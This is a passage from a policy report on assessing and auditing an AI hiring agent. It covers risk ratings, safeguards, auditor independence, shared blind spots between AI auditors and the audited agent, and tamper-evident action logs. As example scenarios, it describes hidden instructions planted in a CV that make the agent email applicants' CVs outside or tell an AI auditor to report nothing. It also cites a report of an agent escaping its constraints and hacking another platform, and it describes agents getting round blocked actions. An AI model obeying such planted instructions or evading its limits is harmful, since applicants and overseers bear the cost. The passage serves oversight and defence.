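The rule for unknown answers is a more serious weakness. Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since an uncertain safeguard earns little credit. But on risk questions, a department that doesn't know whether its system keeps learning could get a lower risk score than one that knows it does. Agents involve many unknowns, so an employer that borrows the questionnaire should reverse the rule for risk questions.

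HUDERIA lets its users choose how to combine ratings, whether with numbers, a matrix or written rules. It suggests that any method could account for both grave harm to a few people and slighter harm to many. This flexibility helps when a system is unusual, but two competent teams could rate the same agent quite differently. An employer could also choose its method after seeing which one gives the more favorable result, so it should set its scales before it rates anything.

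Rijo explains that in Mantelero's method, assessors rate each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. This seems the best approach for a hiring agent, because an average would let good data security offset discrimination.

ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO, 2025) gives guidance on how AI systems may affect individuals, groups and society. The table of contents of the Australian edition, *AS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (Standards Australia, 2025), lists an example template and separate headings for system failure and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Both headings are useful for agents, because an outsider can misuse an agent through hidden instructions, and an agent can also fail through a series of individually harmless actions with no one at fault.

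The EU template is still a draft, which the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced on 16 November 2026, with comments open until 15 January 2027. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, wrote the template with advice from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights and is recruiting deployers to try it on their own systems. Once it is final, deployers covered by the EU AI Act's *Article 27* will have to use it and notify the authorities of the results. The hiring company is not covered but could still use its questions. Organisations that want a fuller method now can use ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which has five phases and a questionnaire and is written mainly for public authorities.

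### Whom to consult

The employer should consult people outside the project team before it settles the ratings, since they may know of harms the team has not considered. Canadian departments must involve their lawyers from the concept stage, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also directs them to consult privacy officials and diversity specialists. All of these advisers are the project team's colleagues. Consultation as a whole carries only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could score zero on it and still earn 67 points (87%), which is enough for the full reduction.

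The Council of Europe recommends considering the views of people who are disproportionately at risk, particularly vulnerable to harm, or least able to influence how the system works. It also asks team members to consider how their own backgrounds limit what they notice. But consultation is optional in HUDERIA, the Council's assessment method, and the detailed resources for it were unfinished when the Council published the method in April 2026. ISO distinguishes directly affected parties from other interested ones, which is a helpful way to start a list of people to consider.

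For the hiring agent, rejected applicants have the most at stake and are the hardest to reach, because the employer has no further contact with them. The employer could invite some of last year's applicants to comment and pay them for their time. Disability organisations and groups for people returning to work could describe problems that individual applicants may not want to raise with an employer. Recruiters can describe the feedback they would give the agent when they are busy. These people may point out, for example, that applicants often mention medical treatment when they ask to move an interview, although none of them can estimate an error rate.

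### Rating the hiring agent

Suppose the employer adopts Mantelero's four levels and defines them in advance. Likelihood is the chance that a scenario occurs at least once in a year. The number of people affected in a year is low if it is under 10, medium from 10 to 99, high from 100 to 499, and very high at 500 or more. The figures below are illustrative.

In the first scenario, the agent wrongly rejects applicants at scale. Before launch, the employer runs the agent on old applications and asks recruiters to read a random sample of those it rejected. The recruiters would have interviewed 3% of the applicants in the sample. At 27,000 rejections a year, that rate amounts to 810 people wrongly rejected. Each loses a chance at one job, which the employer rates as medium severity. That rating could be too low, because if many employers use the same vendor, one applicant could meet the same error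 at all of them. The Council of Europe also asks about cumulative effects when several systems do the same job.

In the second scenario, an applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to send all the applications for a vacancy to an outside address. The agent follows the instruction and emails 200 applicants' CVs, which the employer cannot get back.

The third scenario is a chain of harmless actions. An applicant emails to ask to postpone an interview because of chemotherapy. The agent reads the email to find a new date and stores a note that the applicant has limited availability. When the applicant applies for another job, the agent uses the note and ranks the application lower. The employer estimates that this could happen to 40 people a year.

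| Scenario | Severity | Likelihood | People affected in a year | Difficulty of reversal | Effect of requiring approval for rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejection at scale | Medium | Very high | 810 (very high) | High | People affected fall to 270 (high) |
| Hidden instruction in a CV | High | Medium | 200 (high) | Very high | None |
| Health information in memory | High | High | 40 (medium) | High | Little, unless the recruiter sees the stored note |

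The last column assumes that recruiters catch two in three wrongful rejections. This reduces the number of people affected to 270, but those people are no better off than before, and some wrongful rejections remain almost certain. If recruiters hurry and catch only one in ten, 729 people are affected and the rating returns to very high. The improvement therefore depends on an assumption that the employer cannot confirm until recruiters have done the work for some time.

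Requiring approval for rejections doesn't stop a hidden instruction from making the agent email CVs, because sending an email doesn't trigger the approval step. It also does little for the applicant with cancer, because a recruiter who sees only the CV and the score can't tell that applicant's low ranking from any other. An employer that added only approval would address the best-known risk and leave the other two almost unchanged.

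### Choosing safeguards and accepting the rest

The Council of Europe ranks responses to harm in order of preference: avoid it, reduce it, restore people to their earlier position and, where nothing else works, compensate them. The employer can largely avoid the health scenario by preventing the agent from storing anything it reads in emails. It can make the hidden instruction much less dangerous by limiting outgoing email to fixed templates and to the address on each application. Approval reduces wrongful rejections. Some applicants who are still wrongly rejected can be restored to their earlier position if the employer offers a review by a recruiter while the vacancy is open. The employer could also introduce the agent in one department first, since the Council of Europe counts phased deployment as a safeguard.

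After these changes, the main remaining risk is about 270 wrongful rejections a year. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how often recruiters wrongly rejected people without the agent. If they wrongly rejected 2% of the same 27,000 people, or 540, the agent with approval is an improvement. If they wrongly rejected 0.5%, or 135, the agent saves time but doubles the number of wrongful rejections.

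A named person has to accept this risk, ideally a senior manager who can switch the agent off and will answer for the results. The project leader has too much interest in the launch, and the vendor has no authority to accept risks on behalf of applicants. The written record should include the estimate, the comparison with recruiters, the reasons and the date. If the remaining risk is high, the GDPR requires the employer to consult the data protection authority before it starts using the agent.

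### Turning conditions into audit criteria

Each condition needs to be specific enough for an outsider to judge whether it is true. An auditor cannot check whether an employer "maintains appropriate human oversight". For the hiring agent, the employer could write the following.

| Condition on use | Criterion for the later audit |
|---|---|
| A recruiter approves every rejection | Every rejection in the action log follows an approval by a named recruiter, with no exceptions |
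| Recruiters review rejections properly | When the employer secretly adds known wrongful rejections to the queue, recruiters catch at least two in three |
| The agent emails only the applicant concerned | Every test attempt to send other text, or to use another address, fails |
| The memory holds only job-related feedback from recruiters | A random sample of stored notes contains nothing from applicants' emails |
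| Nobody connects a tool before an assessment | The agent's live permissions match the inventory exactly |

The second criterion is the most valuable, because it tests the assumption behind the rating. If recruiters catch only half of the planted errors, the estimate of 270 is wrong, and the manager who accepted it should know. Writing the criteria also improves the assessment, because a team that can't say what evidence would show a condition had failed probably hasn't decided what the condition means.

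### General-purpose agents

This procedure works fairly well for an agent with one job, but critics doubt that it can work for a general-purpose agent, which staff may ask to do almost anything. Reed and colleagues provide a good basis for this objection. They note that the user still sets the goal, but the agent chooses the means. Its actions can therefore be unexpected even when its goal is not, and control measures that rely on people foreseeing risks may become "increasingly unworkable". An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of ten steps also has ten billion possible sequences, too many for any team to write scenarios for them all.

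The usual reply is that nobody has to predict what an agent will do if its permissions cover only what someone has assessed. An agent that cannot open the payroll system cannot leak salaries, whatever it plans. Kumar similarly argues that even the most sophisticated model cannot retrieve data it cannot reach. The employer then has to assess only a finite list of permissions, rather than every sequence of actions the agent might take.

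The reply is right about harms that require specific access, such as the leak of 200 CVs. It is much weaker for harms that an agent can cause with the permissions it needs for its job. A hiring agent can wrongly reject a candidate using only a CV, a ranking and an email, and no employer could remove its access to those. Some permissions are so broad that an assessor who knows the agent has them still knows very little about what it can do. An agent that can write and run code, or use a web browser while logged in to company accounts, in effect has many tools that aren't on any list.

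The limits can also fail. Reed and colleagues note that an agent may escape constraints that hinder its goal, and cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* about an OpenAI agent that hacked another company's platform. Few office agents are likely to do anything so dramatic, but the employer should test its restrictions before relying on them.

A practical approach is to assess each use of an agent. An employer with a general office agent could approve it for drafting documents and scheduling meetings, give it an account that reaches only the files and calendars for those tasks, and require a new assessment before anyone uses it for recruitment. Even then, a manager could paste 50 CVs into a chat window and ask for the best five. No permission setting would prevent this, because the agent needs only the pasted text. The employer would have to forbid the practice and check the action log for it.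 If it can do neither, its assessment covers only the uses it anticipated.

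## Choosing the auditor

The impact assessment gives the employer a list of conditions and a criterion for each, but someone still has to check them. The auditor could be the employer's own staff, a firm the employer hires, a firm someone else appoints, a public body, or researchers who work without the employer's help.

Some agents don't need an outside auditor. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether independent review is needed depends on how an organisation uses a model. The same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening justifies an independent review. The paper's criteria include how severe and reversible the harm is, how much autonomy the system has, and whether people can contest its decisions, and the hiring agent does badly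 on all of these. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in a larger market for evaluation, although here they argue for limiting it.

### The candidates

| Auditor | Expertise | Incentives | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Knows the business well, may know little about testing AI | Careers depend on the audited organisation | Wide access if managers allow it |
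| Firm that the audited company pays | Ranges from specialist AI testing to general checks of procedures | Wants the next contract | Whatever the contract grants |
| Auditor that a third party appoints or pays | Depends on whom the third party chooses | Answers to the third party | Access can be a legal or contractual right |
| Public institute or regulator | Technical in the institutes, legal among regulators | Takes no fee from the company | Institutes mostly rely on cooperation, while regulators can compel |
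| Outside researchers | Often deep but narrow | Gain a reputation by publishing problems | None beyond public access |

An internal team could check the hiring agent every month at little cost and would know which recruiters tend to hurry, but its members work for the organisation whose project they are judging. Brundage and colleagues accept that internal auditors may have some independence from product teams, but they don't think internal audit alone can give outsiders credible assurance.

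An outside firm that the company pays has usually seen how other organisations' systems fail. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise as possible advantages of outside assessment over internal review. It adds that it is notoriously hard to build tests that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know, and outside assessors have this problem too.

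Some outside firms do work that isn't really auditing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, describes outsiders who supply extra expertise or staff when a developer needs them, mainly to design specialised tests and much less to check the developer's claims. A customer who hears that "third parties" assessed a model should ask what those parties were asked to do.

A regulator or an insurer could appoint the auditor instead. Brundage and colleagues think insurers suit this role because they need accurate estimates of risk. Insurers are less suited to appointing an auditor for the hiring agent, because rejected applicants who never suspect an error make no claim. The insurer loses nothing from such errors, so it has little reason to pay someone to find them.

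Public institutes employ technical staff and do not depend on fees. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. National institutes often concentrate on security risks and test developers' models by agreement, so an employer could not expect one to examine its hiring agent. The European think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to consider expanding such bodies and supporting a market for private assessors. Regulators have stronger powers. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can audit an employer's use of personal data without the employer's agreement, but it decides whom to audit.

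Outside researchers have the weakest position in law. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and researchers who probe a model risk losing access or facing legal threats. Experts at a workshop described by Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, also called for legal protection for outside evaluators. The advantage of outside researchers is that they depend less on developers than a firm that lives on developers' fees. In a discussion of *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, writes that losing official relationships with developers "would be a bummer but by no means an existential threat".

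### When the audited company pays

Suppose an audit firm charges the employer $60,000 a year and hopes to keep the contract for five years. A severe first report puts $240,000 of later fees at risk. Both sides know the employer can choose a more lenient firm next year, so the employer doesn't need to make threats. The auditor may soften its wording, or agree at the outset to leave out the most awkward part of the system.

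Paying an auditor the same fee whatever the result does not make it independent of the developer. Brundage and colleagues note that the auditor may still think future work depends on favourable findings, and they compare the danger with the rubber-stamping in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Unpaid evaluators have a similar problem if they need the developer's permission to examine its next model. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that the developer controls the terms whether it pays for an evaluation or only invites one.

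In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies, with access much like an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of this work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that evaluators could lose their independence if a developer has too much control over their access, notes or records. The evaluators would see more than an ordinary outside firm, but the company could have more influence over what information they can leave with.

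Auditors have criticised the White House Accord, under which six companies are to hire external auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could test safeguards that it helped to design, or accept a scope that leaves out major risks, and customers might still read its report as a general endorsement. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by someone who sells audits, adds that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

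Both writers would benefit from rules that keep out cheaper competitors. Their argument is still persuasive, because a thorough audit costs more and is more likely to report problems, so a buyer who only wants a certificate has reason to choose a less thorough auditor.

### Remedies for the conflict

The proposed remedies range from disclosure to taking the choice of auditor away from the company.

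A public register, such as the one California plans, shows buyers which auditors are in the market. It does not change who pays them, so a registered auditor may still be inclined to please a client to win next year's contract.

**Limits on money and personal ties.** Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid depending on one client, keep audits separate from consulting, and disclose financial ties. They also want a waiting period before people move between an auditor and a company it audits. Under rules in other fields, a client often counts as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor with few clients would find it hard to stay under that limit. If its only clients were the six companies in the Accord and each paid the same, it would receive about 17% of its income from each.

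US law requires the lead partner on a listed company's financial audit to step down after five years, and a similar rotation rule could apply to auditors of AI agents or their firms. A firm that knows its contract will end has less to lose from a severe final report. But each new auditor must learn the system from the beginning, and a client in a small market may soon run out of qualified firms.

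**Assigned auditors.** If someone else chooses the auditor, the company cannot shop for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues list several ways to fund this, including payments from insurers, a regulator-run fund, and an industry levy. They find little evidence about which works best and recommend none of them, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. The Accord's deadline for companies to hire their own auditors is December 31, 2026.

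**Oversight of auditors.** The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The board sets standards for the auditors of listed companies and inspects their work. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and fine it for serious violations. Inspectors could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, then compare the conclusions. This would catch careless work regardless of who paid for the audit, but setting up such a body would require new laws and probably take years. Some of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. Those organisations could gain from more auditing, but the new body would also inspect any that became auditors.

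**ISO/IEC 42006** (2025) sets requirements, including impartiality, for bodies that certify an organisation's procedures for managing AI (its AI management system). An employer could use it to choose a certifier, but the certificate would not show whether the agent rejects suitable applicants. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) points out that the standard does not address whether the auditor's AI tools share components with the system under audit.

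Assigned auditors and oversight would help the most, because they change who chooses the auditor or who checks the work. An employer can't create either by itself, but it can write rotation and the limits on money into its next contract.

### Too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced AI. At the time, METR, one of the best-known evaluators, had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. These organisations could not meet the demand if every leading developer wanted the most rigorous kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe.

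Lawmakers have added to that demand. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, observes that the Illinois law requires an audit but describes a profession that does not exist. Kalkar and colleagues report that the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations that the government licenses. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI must obtain independent evaluations only as far as they can find qualified assessors, which makes some allowance for the shortage.

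The shortage also makes independence harder to enforce. Many people who understand these systems have worked for a leading developer or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake in the audited company from leading the audit. They would still let a recent employee do a narrow technical task under someone else, provided the connection is disclosed. This is a reasonable compromise, though a lead auditor who cannot follow the technical work may approve whatever the specialist concludes.

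Brundage and colleagues describe ordinary security auditing as mature. Employers can find many firms to check who has access to an agent's settings, but fewer that could judge whether its rankings are fair. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance in general as fragmented and largely ad hoc. The AICPA (the US accountants' association) and the certification company AIUC have tried to combine these skills in a joint offering. Desai says it pairs an established examination of security controls with technical tests of AI agents, which the assessors repeat every quarter. Desai calls the offering promising, but warns that better methods alone do not make assessors competent or independent.

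Some states have begun to identify qualified organisations. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Connecticut's pilot programme can select up to five expert-led bodies to assess AI systems against the state's risk standards, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence for bodies independent of the AI industry. Neither measure provides training, so the number of auditors may grow slowly even as the number of credentials rises.

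### AI systems as auditors

AI systems could relieve part of the shortage. An auditor could use one to write thousands of test CVs or to read every rejection the hiring agent sends. The system could finish the reading in a fraction of the 900 hours a person would need and pass the doubtful cases to people.

In February 2026, Park, Barreto and colleagues tested how people audit with help from AI agents (*Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, 2026). They recruited 71 students, most of whom had never tried to make an AI system fail on purpose. Each student spent 12 minutes looking for failures in a shopping assistant without AI help and 12 minutes with it, in varying order. In the assisted session, one AI agent suggested attacks, another looked for failures in the conversation, and a third drafted the report.

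The students' average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. They also tried a wider range of attacks. The attacks they wrote themselves succeeded more often in the assisted session than in the unassisted one (12.9% against 4.4%), possibly because the students had picked up ideas from the agent's suggestions. Still, 35 of the 71 students found nothing in either session.

The students themselves decided whether an attack had succeeded. In the assisted session they could see an AI assessment when deciding, so some of the increase may reflect a change in judgement. The detecting agent flagged 275 of 310 exchanges, and the students chose the same category of failure for 96% of those. Yet they counted only 51 of the 310 as successful attacks, and some complained that the agent reported too much. They also submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged.

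These results support using AI to suggest where to look, but are evidence against letting it write the findings. Professional auditors might edit more carefully than the students, who had 12 minutes, but the experiment did not test them.

Park and colleagues interviewed four AI evaluation practitioners. The practitioners wanted to know how current the auditing agents' attacks were and whether a successful attack could be repeated after a repair. Some also worried that a model used to audit another might carry its own blind spots into the audit. That concern applied to the experiment, in which the helper agents and the shopping assistant all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

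Accountancy firms have used automated tools for longer, but they do not always check these tools well. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review by the UK's Financial Reporting Council, which found that none of the six largest UK firms formally monitored how its automated tools affected audit quality.

### Grading the auditor's independence

Professional codes usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander instead grade independence from 0 to 3. One scale covers who controls the auditor, and another covers which technical components the auditor's AI shares with the audited agent.

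| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Model family and version, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different model version |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service, with a different model family, vendor and tools |
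| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component, and it has a separate route to the data |

A third scale grades whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, because a weakness on any scale can make the conclusion unreliable. If the vendor will not disclose which model it uses, the grade for shared components cannot exceed 1.

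An auditor that shares components with the agent can fail in the same way. Suppose an applicant hides an instruction in a CV telling any AI system that reads it to report nothing unusual. If the instruction deceives the hiring agent, it may well deceive an auditor built on the same model, since the auditor has to read the same CV.

### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model from reliability engineering, where it describes backup equipment that fails at the same time as the equipment it is meant to back up. Let γ be the probability that a shared component makes both the agent and the auditor miss a fault. If that does not happen, each misses the fault independently with probability q. Then

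- each one misses the fault with probability p = γ + (1 − γ)q;
- both miss it with probability γ + (1 − γ)q².

Several components can contribute to γ. If a shared model causes a joint miss with probability 0.2 and a shared tool does so with probability 0.125, then γ = 1 − (0.8 × 0.875) = 0.3.

With γ = 0.3 and q = 0.2, the agent and the auditor each miss 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 of all faults, and both miss the same 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2² = 0.328. If the auditor had the same miss rate but its misses were independent of the agent's, both would miss only 0.44² = 0.194.

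Of 1,000 faults, the agent would miss 440. The same-family auditor would catch 112 of those and the independent auditor 246, although the two are equally good when tested alone. Adding more auditors widens the gap.

| Number of AI auditors | Faults missed by all, same family | Faults missed by all, fully independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 328 | 194 |
| 2 | 306 | 85 |
| 3 | 301 | 37 |
| Any larger number | Always more than 300 | Approaches 0 |

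A company could run 50 auditors from the same family, and even if they all agreed that the agent was sound, they would still miss the 300 faults that come from the shared components.

The values 0.3 and 0.2 are only illustrations, and nobody has measured γ for audits of agents. The floor of 300 also depends on the model. Ghanem and Al-Bander show that if some faults are harder to find than others, two reviewers can miss the same faults just as often, but adding more reviewers keeps reducing the share missed. In one of their comparisons, the model with a floor and the model with varying difficulty give almost the same result for two reviewers. With nine, the model with a floor leaves 4.64% of faults undetected, and the model with varying difficulty leaves 0.94%. Experiments would need panels of at least three reviewers to tell which model is more accurate.

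Buying the auditor from a different vendor helps, but may not make it fully independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent ones. Those judges were scoring AI-generated text, so the figure may not apply to audits.

### Control of the auditor against choice of model

The same paper compares an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family with an internal team that uses different technology. Its results come from a mathematical model with stated parameters that the authors chose rather than measured. They assume that an outside firm reports 90% of what it finds and an internal team reports 60%. Their assumed values for shared failures imply that a same-family auditor catches 9.9% of the faults the agent missed, while an auditor with no shared AI component catches 85.9%.

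For a hidden instruction that suppresses a warning, the outside firm therefore finds and reports 8.9% (0.9 × 9.9%) of the faults that the agent missed, while the internal team finds and reports 51.6% (0.6 × 85.9%). On these assumptions, a company gains more by changing the technology the auditor uses than by changing who employs the auditor.

That conclusion depends on how honest the internal team is. If its managers suppressed nine in ten of its findings, it would report 8.6%, slightly less than the outside firm. The model also ignores anything human auditors find themselves, as well as false alarms, which could be numerous, judging by the students' experience. The figures are useful mainly for showing that an outside firm can be independent in its contract but much less so in its tools.

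### An auditor for the hiring agent

The vendor may offer the employer a favourable audit report that it bought for the product. The employer should read the report carefully, but Kalkar and colleagues argue that findings should apply only to the version and setting the evaluator examined. This employer has its own job requirements, recruiters and stored feedback, so it needs its own audit.

A sensible choice is an outside firm for the yearly audit and an internal team for routine checks in between. The board's audit committee should choose the firm, rather than the HR department, which wants the agent to succeed. The contract could run for three years at a fixed fee, after which another firm takes over. During that time, the firm should do no consulting for the employer or the vendor, and the employer should supply less than 10% of the firm's income. If the firm also meets New York City's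 definition of an independent auditor, it could also do the bias audit that the city requires.

The audit firm needs people who can test AI systems and people who understand employment discrimination. It should also bring in experienced recruiters from elsewhere to judge rejected applications, since the employer's own recruiters approved those rejections.

Checking some of the criteria doesn't require AI. A short program can check whether a named recruiter approved every rejection and whether the agent's permissions match the inventory. The program doesn't use the agent's model, and anyone can rerun it and get the same answer.

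The firm could use an AI system from a different model family to find doubtful cases among the 27,000 rejections. Suppose it flags 1,500. The outside recruiters read all of those, plus a random 600 from the remaining 25,500, which takes 70 hours at two minutes each. Only the random sample can reveal what the AI auditor misses. If the recruiters find six wrongful rejections among the 600, there are probably about 255 among all the applications that the AI auditor did not flag.

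This arrangement gets grade 2 for control of the auditor. It gets the same grade for shared components if the vendor discloses its model and the firm uses separate tools. The employer should make that disclosure a condition of the vendor's contract and require notice before any change of model. Otherwise the vendor could switch to the auditor's model family midyear without the employer or the auditor knowing.

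## Records and access the auditor needs

The audit firm can check the agent against the employer's criteria only if it can see what the agent did. The employer's systems hold some of that evidence, but the vendor and the model developer, which did not hire the auditor, hold the rest.

### Three levels of access

With black-box access, an auditor can only send a system inputs and look at the outputs. Gray-box access adds some internal information, such as logs, settings and interviews with staff. White-box access covers everything, including the model's parameters and the company's documents. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, outside researchers and users typically have black-box access, trusted outside auditors have gray-box access, and a company's own teams have white-box access.

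| Access | What an auditor of the hiring agent could do | Questions it can answer | Questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Submit test CVs and compare the rankings | Does a career gap lower the rank of an otherwise identical CV? | How did the agent treat real applicants? |
| Partial (gray-box) | Read the action log, stored notes, instructions and permissions, and interview recruiters | Did a recruiter approve every rejection? | Did anyone withhold records? What in the model produced a low rank? |
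| Full (white-box) | Examine the model, its training data and all relevant documents | Does something in the model or its training explain a skewed ranking? | Did someone tamper with the monitoring equipment itself? |

Brundage and colleagues give examples of what an audit at each level could conclude about a leading model developer. After three weeks of queries, an auditor might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. After months of partial access, it might report that it reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that the first audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the second $1 million or more. Audits with full, continuous access could cost several million dollars a year.

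An employer needs much less access than this. By querying the agent alone, an auditor could check only one of the five criteria in the employer's impact assessment, the one on outgoing email. Checking the other four requires the action log, the stored notes, the live permissions or a way to add test cases to the recruiters' queue. None of the five requires the model's parameters, so partial access is worth negotiating for, rather than full access.

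### What an action log must hold

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises agent developers to log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. The reasoning traces show how the agent broke down its goal and which plans it rejected. AAIF, a foundation that promotes open standards for agents, adds that a record should show what the agent requested, what actually happened, and which model and policy versions were in force at the time.

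A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls a rule "undecidable" when none of the relevant entries contains a field the rule depends on. If the hiring agent's log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't use it to tell whether recruiters approved the rejections, however many entries it has.

Logs often leave out failed attempts, retries and approvals. In an example from the same paper, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent sends a modified version after a person approves it. An auditor who sees only the final email can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* also argues that ordinary logs aren't enough for high-risk work, because many failures come from how people delegate and oversee tasks.

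The auditor also needs to know which system recorded an approval. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email. The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm one email in the chat window. But the firm's authorization server, which issues permissions, has no approval for that recipient and attachment, so the only evidence of permission comes from the agent that needed it. The hiring company should therefore record approvals in software separate from the agent, and each approval should name the applicant.

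### The entry for one rejected applicant

A usable entry for one application might look like this. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry for application 18442, 14 March 2028 | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Rank all applicants for vacancy 731 and prepare rejections | Agent |
| Versions | Agent 4.2, instructions version 12, exact model version | Vendor's software |
| Information read | The CV, job requirements version 3, stored notes 88 and 112 | Agent |
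| Tool calls | 09:12:05, ranked the applicant 171st of 240; 09:12:40, tried to send a rejection | Agent |
| Block | 09:12:40, stopped the email because it found no approval | Email software |
| Approval | Recruiter 14 opened the application at 10:41:07 and approved this rejection at 10:41:26 | Approval software |
| Result | 10:41:31, delivered the rejection to the address on the application | Mail gateway, the server that all outgoing email passes through |

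The recruiter took 19 seconds, which is too little time to judge a CV. Suppose note 112, which a recruiter wrote in January about someone else, reads "too long away from the industry". It is job-related feedback, so it meets the employer's criterion for the memory, but it could lower the rank of everyone with a career gap. The entry shows only that the agent read the note. The auditor would have to rank the CV again without the note, using the same versions, to find out whether it lowered this applicant's rank.

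### Six months of logs and a yearly audit

The AI Act's logging rule leaves most of this detail open. *Article 12*, reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields for remote biometric identification, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result, but not for other uses such as recruitment. European standards bodies are drafting more detailed logging requirements, and Nannini and colleagues reported a target of late 2026 for the most delayed of these bodies' AI standards.

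Both providers and deployers must keep logs for at least six months under the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 19* explains. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, which may be longer.

Keeping records for only six months is not enough for an annual audit. If the employer deletes each entry after six months, an auditor who arrives in early January will find no records for about 15,000 of the year's 30,000 applications. If recruiters' feedback began to skew the ranking in February, the auditor would see only rankings from after the change, so the agent might look consistent.

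Keeping the logs for 15 months would cover a full year and leave the auditor three months to work. But data protection law takes precedence over the AI Act on this point, and an employer may struggle to justify keeping every CV that long. It could instead let the audit firm collect a random sample each quarter, before the employer deletes anything.

### How far to trust a record

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence on scales that include one for evidence. The evidence score ranges from 0 to 3 and depends on who could falsify a record without the auditor noticing.

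| Grade | Type of record | Who could still falsify it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account of what it did | The agent, and anyone who controls it |
| 1 | A log that the provider controls | The provider, or an operator with access to the log |
| 2 | A signed log whose fingerprints an outside party also holds | A provider that invents an entry before signing it |
| 3 | A record from attested hardware | Someone who compromises the hardware or its attestation |

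An agent's explanation of why it rejected someone is grade 0 evidence. An auditor can use it to decide where to look, but shouldn't base a finding on it.

Grade 2 relies on hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever the data changes. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could still hide the change by recalculating every later hash, so an outside party needs to save a copy of the latest hash at regular intervals.

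For grade 3, the agent runs in a protected part of a processor, and the processor signs a statement identifying the exact code that is running. This prevents the provider from inventing records, but it doesn't show that the code behaved well.

The AI Act requires logs but, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, does not require them to be tamper-evident. The employer's other choices gave the hiring audit grade 2 on the other two scales, but a log that is not tamper-evident would lower the whole audit to grade 1.

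In Ghanem and Al-Bander's mathematical model, an auditor working from ordinary provider logs cannot detect rewritten logs or secret coordination between AI systems, even if a regulator appoints the auditor and it shares no AI components with the agent. Detecting either requires tamper-evident records. In this model, attested hardware helps only if the provider might fabricate records from the start. For the hiring agent, grade 2 seems a sensible target.

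Nian and colleagues found that checking actions before they run and keeping tamper-evident records added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds. If the hiring agent makes 20 tool calls per application and each takes that much longer, the total delay is about 83 minutes a year. Only two of the existing approaches they surveyed keep tamper-evident records.

### Authentic but incomplete

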